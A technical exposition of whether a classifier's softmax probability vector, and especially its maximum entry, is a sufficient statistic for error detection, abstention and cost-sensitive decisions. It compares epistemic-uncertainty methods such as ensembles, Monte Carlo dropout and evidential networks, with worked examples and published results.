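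These gains are much larger than any difference between scores in the ten-class tests, and GEN achieved them using only the softmax probabilities. They support the view that small probabilities carry information about unfamiliarity when there are many classes. However, the comparison with energy doesn't measure how much GEN improves on the MSP. GEN also has two settings, γ and M, that the MSP lacks and that need to be chosen on data separate from the test set. The results concern unfamiliar inputs, so they don't justify replacing the MSP for catching errors on familiar ones.

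## When a probability vector is a sufficient statistic

In most tests of error detection, the rest of the probability vector added almost nothing to the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The rest of the vector cannot add anything when the MSP is a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps all the information the data hold about a stated target. With more than two classes, the MSP is sufficient for some targets but not for others, even though the usual uncertainty scores agree only when there are two classes.

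### What sufficiency means for a prediction

Fisher introduced sufficiency in 1922 for estimating an unknown quantity from data. If someone tosses a coin 100 times to estimate its chance of heads, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses contains no further information about that chance. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, adapts the idea to classification, with the label in place of the unknown quantity. A summary T(x) of an input x is sufficient for the label Y if, for every class k,

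P(Y = k | T(x), x) = P(Y = k | T(x))

This means that for someone who already knows the summary, seeing the input as well doesn't change the probability of any class.

A score is sufficient only for a particular target, so a claim that it "is sufficient" is incomplete unless it names the target. For example, if two hospital scanners produce images from which a doctor could make the same diagnoses with the same probabilities, a summary of an image may be sufficient for the diagnosis but contain no information about which scanner produced the image. Research on fairness also uses the word in a narrower sense. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) defines a score as satisfying sufficiency if a person's group, such as their sex, adds no information about the label once the score is known. Other facts about the person may still add information.

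In 1990, Denker and leCun hoped that the output of their digit-reading network would be a sufficient statistic for the label. The network typically had about 400 inputs and ten outputs, and estimating the density of examples is far easier in ten dimensions than in 400. If the outputs were sufficient, Denker and leCun could estimate the density in the smaller space without losing any information relevant to choosing the digit.

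The posterior vector is always sufficient for the label. If the first class is cat, every input whose posterior is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a 70% chance of being a cat, and knowing which of these inputs you have doesn't change that chance. The same argument works for any number of classes. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) proves the result for a two-valued label, and *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for many classes, using a linear transformation of the posterior vector.

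A sufficient summary must give the same class probabilities as the input itself, so inputs with different posteriors must have different summaries. The posterior is therefore the coarsest sufficient summary, which statisticians call minimal. *Simultaneous causal inference for multiple treatments via sufficiency* (2014) shows this for medical treatments instead of classes. With two treatments, the minimal sufficient summary is a single number, the probability that a person with given characteristics receives one of them. With K classes, the posterior has K − 1 free numbers because the last entry follows from the others, so a sufficient summary needs one number for two classes and two for three.

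### Sufficiency and calibration

A classifier can be calibrated without its output being a sufficient statistic. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example with two equally common kinds of input. The probability of the positive class is 0.9 for one kind and 0.1 for the other. A classifier that always outputs the base rate of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of all inputs are positive. But it gives both kinds the same output, so the input contains much information about the label that the output lacks.

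A classifier can also be sufficient without being calibrated. Suppose a network computes the true two-class posterior and then doubles its logits. A posterior of 0.7 becomes 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 0.845. Predictions made at 0.845 are correct only 70% of the time, so the network is overconfident. But the doubling loses no information, because anyone who knows about it can convert 0.845 back to 0.7.

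Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate these two faults by splitting the expected loss into three parts: the calibration error; the grouping loss, which measures the information in the input that is lost in the score; and the uncertainty that remains even when the posterior is known. The split holds for any number of classes and any proper loss. The next table applies it to the example, using the two-class Brier score.

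| Output for the two kinds of input | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Remaining uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Base rate: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Doubled logits: 0.988 and 0.012 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The grouping loss is zero exactly when the score is sufficient for the label. Only the posterior has zeros in both of the first two columns, so a vector that is both calibrated and sufficient must equal the posterior. Here calibration must hold for the whole vector, not only for its largest entry.

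A recalibration method that takes only the score as its input can reduce the calibration error, but it can't recover information that the score has lost. In the table, such a method could fully correct the doubled logits but couldn't improve the base-rate classifier. According to a lemma in *Beyond calibration* (2022), an invertible correction leaves the grouping loss unchanged. Temperature scaling is invertible for any number of classes, so it neither adds nor removes information about the label. A correction that merges different scores can remove information. For example, replacing equally common outputs of 0.9 and 0.7, both accurate, with their average of 0.8 keeps the classifier calibrated but raises the grouping loss under squared error by 0.01.

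Tasche proves that, with two classes, any score is sufficient for the label if it ranks inputs exactly as the posterior probability of the positive class does. This covers the doubled logits. Tasche quotes Zadrozny and Elkan's 2002 claim that most learning methods meet this requirement, but he is rightly sceptical. Higher scores usually do go with a higher frequency of positives on average, but the theorem requires the right order for every pair of inputs, given everything the input contains. The ankle boots and handwritten digits that produced the same logits in an earlier example violate this requirement, because they share a score but differ in their probability of being a boot.

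Tasche also connects sufficiency to decisions. Suppose missing a positive incurs a loss of 1 − t and a false alarm incurs a loss of t, with t between 0 and 1. A summary of the input is sufficient for a two-class label exactly when it allows the lowest possible average loss at every value of t. In the example with posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss at t = 0.5 is 0.05 with the best use of the input and 0.25 with only the base rate. At t = 0.95 both give 0.025, because false alarms are then penalized so heavily that the best policy is to call every input negative. A summary that is not sufficient can therefore be as good as the full input for a particular decision.

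### The chance that a prediction is right

Error detection requires predicting only whether the classifier is right, which is a narrower target than the label. If the probability vector is the true posterior and the classifier predicts the most probable class, its chance of being right is by definition the largest entry. This holds for any number of classes, and Mucsányi and colleagues prove it as part of a result on proper losses.

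If the true posterior is (0.6, 0.4, 0) or (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), predicting the most likely class is correct 60% of the time. For any number of classes, the probability of being correct depends only on the largest entry, so the MSP of the true posterior is a sufficient statistic for correctness.

This also gives the best rule for abstaining. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, trace it to a 1970 paper by Chow, who considered a classifier that pays 1 for an error and a fixed price ε for abstaining. The expected cost of answering is the chance of error, 1 − MSP. Chow's rule is to abstain when this exceeds ε, or in other words when

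MSP < 1 − ε

If an error costs a firm €100 and sending the case to an expert costs €20, then ε is 0.2 and the firm should accept predictions with an MSP of at least 0.8. At exactly 0.8, both options have an expected cost of €20.

Many users can't quantify how bad it is to abstain but do have a maximum error rate in mind. Franc and Prusa prove that, among all policies that keep the error rate of the answers within this target, the one that answers the most inputs again accepts those with the lowest chance of error. The threshold now depends on the target and the mix of inputs. Suppose a third of the inputs have a 5% chance of error, a third 15% and a third 40%, and the target is 10%. The classifier can answer the first two groups because their average chance of error is 10%, even though every input in the second group is riskier than the target.

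If the target is 12%, answering only those two groups keeps the error rate below the target, but answering all three would raise it to 20%. The best policy therefore also answers a random 14% of the riskiest group. Franc and Prusa note that such borderline cases seldom matter in practice, because few inputs have exactly the same chance of error. Both versions of the problem need only the right ranking, so with a suitable threshold, a score that preserves the order of the true chances of error works as well as the chances themselves.

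### When the vector is only an estimate

A network's output only estimates the posterior, so the argument above does not guarantee that the MSP is enough. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) splits the chance of error into two parts. The Bayes risk is the best possible classifier's chance of error on that input, and the excess risk is whatever the actual classifier adds. For example, if the posterior for a photograph is 0.45 cat and 0.55 dog, the best classifier says dog and is wrong 45% of the time. A network that outputs 0.55 for cat says cat and is wrong 55% of the time, so the excess risk is 10 percentage points. With two classes, the excess risk is at most twice the gap between the estimated and true probabilities, here 20 points. The size of this gap cannot be determined from the vector alone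 and has to be estimated separately.

The vector does contain the predicted class, which can help if the network is more overconfident about some classes than others. Suppose that among predictions with an MSP of 0.9, "cat" is right 95% of the time and "fox" 70% of the time, and that both are equally common. A single MSP threshold would accept or reject all of these predictions. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, accepting them all gives an average loss of 0.175 and rejecting them all gives 0.2. Accepting the cats and rejecting the foxes gives only 0.125. Franc and Prusa cite a 2000 paper in which Fumera and colleagues show that a single threshold for all classes is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and propose a separate threshold for each class.

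Even with two classes, the MSP of an imperfect network may not be sufficient for error detection. The outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same MSP, but if the network is overconfident about only one class, the two predictions have different chances of being correct.

With three or more classes, the runner-up's probability may also help predict whether the top class is correct. Suppose a network often mistakes dogs for cats. When it gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4, "cat" might be right 50% of the time, but when it gives cat 0.6 and dog and fox 0.2 each, "cat" might be right 65% of the time. Someone with enough labelled examples could learn such patterns from the whole vector, and Denker and leCun did this in their statistical step, which used all ten outputs. They also derived a simpler formula, a softmax with a separate scale for each class, because some digits formed tighter clusters than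 others.

Whether these corrections are worth making depends on the network. The per-class scales that Guo and colleagues tried gained little over a single temperature. Per-class thresholds also need enough labelled errors in every class, which are rarely available in a thousand-class problem. It makes sense to start with the MSP and check on held-out data whether predictions with the same MSP are equally accurate across classes.

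### Unequal costs and changed class frequencies

Other decisions also depend on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of skin into mole, wart and melanoma, and two patients have the true posteriors (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). For both, the predicted class is mole and the MSP is 0.5. If all mistakes are equally bad, a doctor can treat the two predictions alike. But suppose missing a melanoma has a loss of 3 and any other mistake has a loss of 1. The expected loss of each answer is the sum of the losses of its possible mistakes, weighted by their probabilities.

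| Answer | Cost with (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | Cost with (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Wart | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Melanoma | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The best answer is "mole" for one patient and "melanoma" for the other. A doctor who receives only "mole, 0.5" can't tell them apart. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, this doctor does best by always answering "melanoma", with an average loss of 0.75. With the full vectors, the average loss is 0.65.

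The rule for abstaining changes in the same way. In Franc and Prusa's general form, the classifier abstains when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. If abstaining has a loss of 0.65, the classifier refers the patient with the lower risk of melanoma, because every answer for that patient has an expected loss of at least 0.7. It answers "melanoma" for the other patient, with an expected loss of 0.6, because that answer is either right or only mildly wrong. A threshold on the MSP would treat both patients the same. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (Patrone and Kearsley, 2025) makes the general point that a classifier built to make the fewest errors may be unsuitable where one kind of mistake carries a heavy penalty.

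The full vector is also useful when the classifier moves to a population in which some classes are more common. If each class still produces the same kinds of image, multiplying each entry by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the entries to sum to one, gives the new posterior. Suppose the two skin photographs came from a specialist clinic where melanoma is four times as common, relative to each of the other two classes, as in the data behind the original posteriors. With weights of 1, 1 and 4, the vector (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) becomes (0.38, 0.31, 0.31), and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) becomes (0.23, 0.05, 0.73).

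One photograph is still most likely to show a mole, while the other probably shows a melanoma. The label "mole" and an MSP of 0.5 would not have been enough to show this. *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* describes the same reweighting and notes that the new frequencies can't be learned from the training data, so the user has to supply them.

With two classes, the predicted class and its probability are enough for all these calculations. If the prediction is "mole" at 0.7, the other class must have 0.3. The predicted class is necessary because an MSP of 0.7 on its own could mean a 70% or a 30% chance of melanoma. With three classes, a prediction of "mole" at 0.5 leaves 0.5 that could be split between wart and melanoma in any way.

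### What a correct top probability says about the rest

So far we have assumed that the posterior is known and asked how much of it to keep. We now ask whether a network whose confidence is correct must also have the correct posterior. Mucsányi and colleagues answer this in Claim 4.7 and the discussion after it, assuming that for every input, the largest output equals the true probability that the prediction is correct.

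With two classes, the output must then equal the posterior. If the network outputs f ≥ 0.5 for class 1, it predicts class 1 with confidence f. The chance of being right is the true probability of class 1, so f equals that probability, and 1 − f equals the true probability of class 0. If f is below 0.5, the same argument applies with the classes exchanged.

With three classes, the confidence can be right even when the predicted class is not the most likely one. Suppose the posterior is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the network outputs (0.33, 0.35, 0.32). It predicts the second class with confidence 0.35, which is that class's true probability, but the first class is more likely. If the network outputs (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) instead, the predicted class and its probability are both right, but it swaps the probabilities of the other two. This output therefore overestimates the risk of missing the third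 class.

A confidence above 0.5 rules out the first of these failures. If the predicted class really has a probability above 0.5, no other class can be more probable, so the prediction must be the best one. With two classes, the confidence is never below 0.5, so this failure can't occur. The other entries can be wrong at any confidence below 1 when there are at least three classes.

The claim requires the confidence to be right for each input separately, which is a much stronger condition than ordinary calibration. The base-rate classifier that always outputs 0.5 has the right confidence on average, but its prediction of "positive" is right 90% of the time for one kind of input and 10% of the time for the other. A perfect reliability diagram therefore does not show that a two-class network has learned the posterior.

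Whether a problem has two classes or more also affects training. Mucsányi and colleagues tried a loss that depends only on the top probability m. It is −log m if the prediction is right and −log(1 − m) if it is wrong. On MNIST the results matched those of cross-entropy, but on CIFAR-10 a small network reached only about 54% accuracy, compared with about 67% for cross-entropy. They attribute the gap to a noisier optimisation problem and state that the two losses have identical solutions.

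But the solutions differ with three or more classes. For the posterior (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), predicting the most likely class with the correct confidence of 0.40 gives an average loss of 0.673. Predicting the second class at 0.35 gives 0.647, and the output (0.33, 0.33, 0.34), which predicts the least likely class, gives 0.581. The loss rewards a network for choosing predictions whose correctness is easy to foresee, including ones that are probably wrong. With two classes, predicting the less likely class doesn't reduce the loss. If the posterior is (0.7, 0.3), predicting the more likely class at 0.7 gives a loss of 0.611, while predicting the other requires a confidence of at least 0.5 and so gives a loss of at least 0.693. The incentive to choose less likely classes may have contributed to the low accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the experiment can't separate its effect from the difficulty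 of the optimisation.

Cross-entropy avoids the problem because it uses the probability of the correct label, whichever class that is. Its average is 1.081 when the output equals the posterior (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). It rises to 1.096 for the output (0.33, 0.35, 0.32), even though that output's top probability, 0.35, exactly matches the posterior for its class.

### In which sense two classes are special

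The table lists which summaries are sufficient for which target. In the first four rows the vector is the true posterior.

| Summary | Target | Two classes | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | Label | Yes | Yes |
| MSP | Whether the prediction is right | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted class and MSP | Label | Yes | No |
| MSP alone | Label | No | No |
| MSP of an imperfect estimate | Whether the prediction is right | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

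"Only in the binary case" is correct for the third row. With two classes, the predicted class and its probability determine the whole posterior, and so every decision that depends on it, but with more classes they do so only in special cases, such as an MSP of 1. The phrase is wrong for error detection, where the MSP of the true posterior is sufficient for any number of classes. It is also wrong for two-class networks with inaccurate probabilities, because two predictions with the same MSP can then have different chances of being right.

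## What a single probability vector cannot say about the model's ignorance

With two classes, an accurate probability for the predicted class determines the whole posterior, but not how much training data supports that probability. An output of 0.5 for "cat" can mean that half of such photographs show cats. It can also mean that the training data contained nothing similar, so another network trained on the same data might have output 0.1 or 0.9. The uncertainty is aleatoric in the first case and epistemic in the second, but the vector is (0.5, 0.5) in both.

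### Two ways to reach 0.5

A second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability vectors, can express the difference. With two classes, the vector has only one free number, the probability ν of class 1. The usual distribution for ν is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b:

mean = a / (a + b)

variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + 1)

Beta(1,1) is flat, so every value of ν between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each label observed after that adds 1 to a if it is class 1, or 1 to b if it is class 2. After 49 labels of each class, the distribution is Beta(50,50), and ν is almost certainly close to 0.5.

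Let ν be the probability of class 1, which is itself uncertain. If a label counts as 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 2, its variance is the average of ν(1 − ν), which comes from randomness in the labels, plus the variance of ν, which comes from ignorance.

| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next label is class 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variance of the next label | 0.25 | 0.25 |
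| Part due to randomness in the labels | 0.167 | 0.2475 |
| Part due to ignorance of ν | 0.083 | 0.0025 |
| Chance that two labels for the same input are both class 1 | 0.333 | 0.2525 |
| Chance of class 1 after observing one more label of class 1 | 0.667 | 0.505 |

The two distributions give the same prediction for a single label but different predictions for a pair of labels. The chance that both labels are class 1 is the average of ν², which equals the squared mean plus the variance. Suppose class 1 means "fails within a year" and a firm buys two machines of the same type. Each machine has a 0.5 chance of failing under either distribution. The chance that both fail is one in three if the firm knows nothing about that type of machine, and about one in four if it has records of 98 earlier ones.

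Ignorance matters to anyone deciding whether to collect more data. In the last row of the table, one new label moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.667 under Beta(1,1) but hardly moves it under Beta(50,50).

### What the mean determines

The chance that the next label is class k is the average of pₖ over the second-order distribution. The mean vector is therefore enough to predict one label and to make any decision whose loss depends on only one label, such as whether to trust a single prediction.

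For any number of classes, the mean vector alone does not determine how ignorant the model is, because distributions with the same mean can represent different amounts of knowledge. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to K classes, with one parameter per class. Dirichlet(1,1,1) and Dirichlet(50,50,50) both have a mean of one third for each class, but the first represents almost no knowledge of the class probabilities and the second a great deal.

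The mean does limit how large the ignorance can be. If ν has mean m, its variance is at most m(1 − m), which occurs when ν is always either 0 or 1. This limit is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 and 0.0099 at a mean of 0.99. The limit applies only if the output is the mean of a justified distribution. When an MNIST network assigns a class probability of 0.99 to random noise, the output is not such a mean, and the high value does not show that the network has much relevant data.

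### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

An ensemble averages the probability vectors of several networks, which act as samples from a second-order distribution. The entropy of this average splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The mutual information is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each member's vector to the average vector. Let p be a member's vector and q the average vector. The average of Σ p log(p/q) is the average of Σ p log p minus the average of Σ p log q. The first term is the negative of the members' average entropy. Because q is the average of the p's, the second term is Σ q log q, which is the negative of q's entropy. The mutual information is therefore the entropy of q minus the average entropy of the members.

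The same split works for a Beta distribution, except that we average over ν instead of over members. The values below are in nats.

| Second-order distribution | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, at 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Two members, both at 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Beta(1,1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

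For a binary label, two ensemble members that give one class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have a mean of 0.5, as do two members that both give it 0.5. In the first pair, each prediction is confident but the two conflict, so nearly all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. In the second pair, both predictions treat the label as random, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) derives a split like this for every strictly proper loss. Cross-entropy gives the entropies above. The Brier score splits 1 − Σp², which with two classes is twice the variance split in the earlier table. With a single network, the average prediction is the network's own prediction, so the epistemic part is zero for every input, including random noise. This zero follows from the formula and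 is not evidence that the network has enough data.

In principle, knowing whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic could guide what to do next. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, review 53 papers on signals such as heart and brain recordings. If the uncertainty about a heart recording is aleatoric, a second reading of the same recording shouldn't help, but another recording might. If it is epistemic, a clinician or a better-trained model could do better. However, De Jong et al. conclude that current methods can't separate the two well enough in classification to justify acting differently on each. They cite, among other evidence, a finding that estimates of the two kinds rank inputs in very similar orders.

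### How networks produce a second-order distribution

In 1990, Denker and leCun described how to put error bars on a network's outputs. Training finds one set of weights, but a limited training set is usually compatible with many others. They approximated the plausible weights by a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained ones, and then calculated how far the outputs vary across it. The variance of an output is

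Σᵢ (sensitivityᵢ)² / (β × curvatureᵢ)

where the sum runs over the weights. The sensitivity is how much the output changes when weight i changes, and the curvature measures how sharply the training loss rises when weight i moves away from its trained value. The factor β expresses overall confidence in the training data, and Denker and leCun acknowledge that it is hard to measure. If a weight has a sensitivity of 0.2 and β × curvature is 40, it adds 0.001 to the variance. If the loss is much flatter and β × curvature is 0.4, it adds 0.1. The error bar is therefore wide when the output depends strongly on weights that the training data barely constrains.

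Laplace approximations also fit a Gaussian to the weights, sometimes only to those of the last layer. This yields a Gaussian distribution over the logits, but *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* explains that no exact formula exists for the average softmax output over such a distribution. Engineers therefore usually draw samples from it, which takes more computation as the number of classes grows. The paper replaces the softmax with other functions whose average has a good approximate formula.

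Deep ensembles take a more direct approach, in which an engineer trains several networks with the same architecture on the same data, starting from different random weights. De Jong and colleagues cite an influential early version with five networks. Training and storing several networks takes a lot of computation and memory, so some researchers instead give one network several output heads. Kalita and Singh use five heads.

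Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same input through the network many times, producing a slightly different probability vector each time. De Jong and colleagues give 50 as the recommended number of runs. The method often requires no retraining, but the repeated runs can make it too slow for continuous patient monitoring.

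Evidential networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution in a single run. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a function that gives each class k a non-negative number eₖ, which they call evidence. Then

αₖ = eₖ + 1

S = Σₖ αₖ

mean probability of class k = αₖ / S

vacuity = K / S

Vacuity measures lack of evidence and equals the number of classes divided by S, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters αₖ. With ten classes and no evidence, every αₖ is 1, each class has a mean probability of 0.1 and the vacuity is 1. With 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, S is 50, the mean probability of that class is 0.82 and the vacuity is 0.2. In the two-class example, Beta(1,1) has a vacuity of 1 and Beta(50,50) has a vacuity of 0.02.

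Sensoy and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an MNIST image of a 1, rotated step by step. An ordinary network labels it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, both with high softmax probability. The evidential network's probabilities drop sharply after about 50 degrees, and its vacuity rises. A user would want this behaviour, but the example is only one image.

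### Whether the spread helps in tests

Epistemic scores should be best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and aleatoric scores should be best at detecting errors. Kotelevskii and Panov tested this with ensembles of 20 networks. The next table gives some of their AUROCs, in percent, averaged over different ways of computing each score.

| Task | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on CIFAR-10 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
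| Errors on CIFAR-100 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 94.5 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers | 84.9 | 74.0 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10 against blurred CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100 against blurred CIFAR-100 | 71.4 | 77.6 | 74.2 |

The epistemic score was best for blurred versions of the training classes and worst for house numbers, where one might expect it to be most useful. Kotelevskii and Panov suggest that a blurred cat still has a meaningful posterior, which the ensemble members can estimate well or badly. A photograph of a pigeon has no correct probabilities in a classifier for cats and dogs, so the members' disagreement can't measure how far they are from the correct ones. The total score, one version of which needs only the ensemble's average vector, was first or second on all six tasks. The aleatoric column doesn't measure only label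 noise, because one of the versions it averages is the entropy of that same average vector. The study did not include a single softmax network for comparison.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, used artificial data to test whether uncertainty rises where training data is absent. They generated two classes of points in a plane, with the class depending only on distance from the centre, so they knew the true probability everywhere. Most points lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, depending on the dataset. They tested six methods on points 80 to 120 units away and 700 to 1,000 units away. Four used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential network. The other two were Gaussian processes and Dirichlet process mixture models, statistical methods whose predictions depend more directly on nearby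 data.

All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where data was plentiful. On the distant points, the neural methods with ReLU units usually gave one class a probability close to 1, with almost no spread. This fits the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because ensemble members that all become certain of the same class far from the data no longer disagree. The Gaussian process gave a probability of about 0.5 on those points, with a wide spread.

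An extreme probability can be correct in this test. Distances from the centre follow gamma distributions with different scales for each class, so one class becomes overwhelmingly more likely far out. In the sparse outer part of one dataset, the networks' probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly. The problem is that the predictions lacked spread, even though no training data had established that the pattern continued that far.

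Another experiment used two classes with identical distributions, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the ensembles' probabilities varied greatly with the training settings and the direction from the centre. Some evidential networks gave 0.5 with a spread close to zero, as if the training data included many labels there. The mixture model gave about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.289, the same as that of Beta(1,1). It was less reliable on the main datasets, where its probabilities far from the data moved towards 1 as the training set grew.

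Grefsrud and colleagues also found that the spread from every method was roughly proportional to √(ν(1 − ν)), where ν is now the mean probability. With two classes, a score that exactly follows this formula ranks inputs in the same order as the MSP, so the spread adds nothing to the ranking to the extent that the formula holds. The researchers caution against generalising from three simple datasets, and they did not test a softmax network on its own. Even so, a user has reason to carefully test a method that can't detect missing data in two dimensions before relying on it for images.

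### Whether labels can teach a network its own ignorance

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), by Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman, raises a more basic objection to evidential networks. Cross-entropy trains a network to output the posterior faithfully, but the paper found that losses for second-order distributions do not train it to represent its ignorance faithfully. The training data gives a label for each input, but not how ignorant the network should be about it.

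Suppose half the labels for some input are class 1. One possible loss is −log of the mean probability of the observed label. This is 0.693 for both Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50), so training with it favours neither. Another loss averages −log of the label's probability over the second-order distribution. It is 1.000 for Beta(1,1) and 0.698 for Beta(50,50), and it keeps falling towards 0.693 as the distribution narrows. Training with this loss therefore favours zero spread, however few labels the network has seen.

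Sensoy and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty for evidence for the wrong classes, but the strength of the penalty then determines the spread. Their preferred loss averages the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution. If the labels are evenly split and the network can output any parameters for this input, the combined loss is lowest at the following values.

| Weight of the penalty | Best distribution | Vacuity |
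|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.12, 1.12) | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | Beta(2.80, 2.80) | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | Beta(25.0, 25.0) | 0.04 |

The number of labels does not affect these results. With a weight of 1, which Sensoy and colleagues reach after ten passes through the training data, the vacuity is 0.89 whether the network was trained on a hundred labels or a million. An input whose label is truly random therefore gets almost the same vacuity as one for which the network has no evidence.

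In a later paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs and his co-authors conclude that no strictly proper loss seems to exist for second-order distributions. Learning them appears to require a prior, an assumption about ν made before seeing the data. The prior matters most when data is scarce. After a single label of class 1, the flat prior Beta(1,1) gives that class a probability of 0.667. The limiting case Beta(0,0) gives it a probability of 1 with no variance, which is far too confident after one observation. The measured ignorance therefore depends partly on the choice of prior. Bengs and his colleagues believe that the difficulty extends beyond evidential networks. An ensemble's spread also depends on choices such as the architecture and the random starting weights, even though it isn't learned from a loss of this kind.

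*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the criticism to regression and counts, and describes the resulting epistemic uncertainty as relative rather than absolute. A relative score can still be useful, just as the MSP can rank errors well when its values are far too high, and the main defence of evidential networks rests on this. Shen and colleagues (2024) also criticised these networks but found that they can detect unfamiliar inputs well, even though their output should not be interpreted as Bayesian uncertainty. The defence supports using vacuity to rank inputs, but not reading a vacuity of 0.2 as a definite amount of missing knowledge.

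### Softmax as an evidential classifier

Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, show that an ordinary softmax classifier fits a simplified version of the evidential framework. If αₖ = exp(zₖ), the mean of the Dirichlet distribution is

αₖ / Σⱼ αⱼ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

which is the softmax. For the photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the sum S of the parameters is 11.11. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probability vector, but S is about 245,000. The two sets of logits would therefore represent very different amounts of evidence.

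Averaging a smooth loss over the Dirichlet distribution provably gives nearly the same result as computing the loss at the mean. The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/S, where S is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. For cross-entropy, this also requires the probability of the correct class to stay away from zero. In the Beta example, the difference is 0.307 when S is 2 and 0.005 when S is 100. An engineer can then train with the simpler loss at the mean and still compute S afterwards.

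The theorem doesn't show that S measures evidence. Adding 10 to all the logits multiplies S by about 22,000 without changing the loss, so the labels don't directly constrain S. Bengs and colleagues' objection applies here too. Ranking inputs by S gives the same order as ranking them by the energy score, which is log S.

Hayta and colleagues tested several versions on one-second recordings of 30 spoken words. They chose thresholds at which 99.9% of the accepted predictions were correct, then measured the share of all test recordings that the classifier both accepted and got right. The table gives average percentages over five training runs.

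| Training | Accuracy without abstaining | Accepted and correct, using entropy | Accepted and correct, using vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 97.2 | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax with evidence penalty | 96.8 | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Evidential, cross-entropy | 96.9 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Evidential, cross-entropy, no penalty | 96.7 | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Evidential, squared error | 96.6 | 80.9 | 80.9 |

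Plain softmax with entropy did best, although results varied between runs. Two standard deviations were 2.4 points for plain softmax and 5.8 for the evidential network with cross-entropy. Vacuity was competitive only when the penalty was used, which suggests that the penalty made it useful rather than the second-order loss.

When the evidential networks used the penalty, entropy and vacuity gave identical results to one decimal place. The penalty may explain this. If it removes all evidence for the losing classes and leaves only evidence e for the top class, then S = K + e and the MSP is (1 + e)/(K + e), which equals 1 − (K − 1)/S. The MSP, entropy and vacuity then depend only on e and rank inputs identically. The network still outputs a second-order distribution, but its spread adds no information beyond its mean. The test covered only familiar recordings, so it measures error detection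 and does not show whether vacuity would help with unfamiliar sounds.

### Softmax as the baseline for costlier methods

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* states that softmax outputs capture only aleatoric uncertainty. This is correct about what the vector represents, since it estimates the posterior and has no separate number for how good that estimate is. De Jong and colleagues agree, and add that this limitation makes ordinary networks overconfident when epistemic uncertainty is high.

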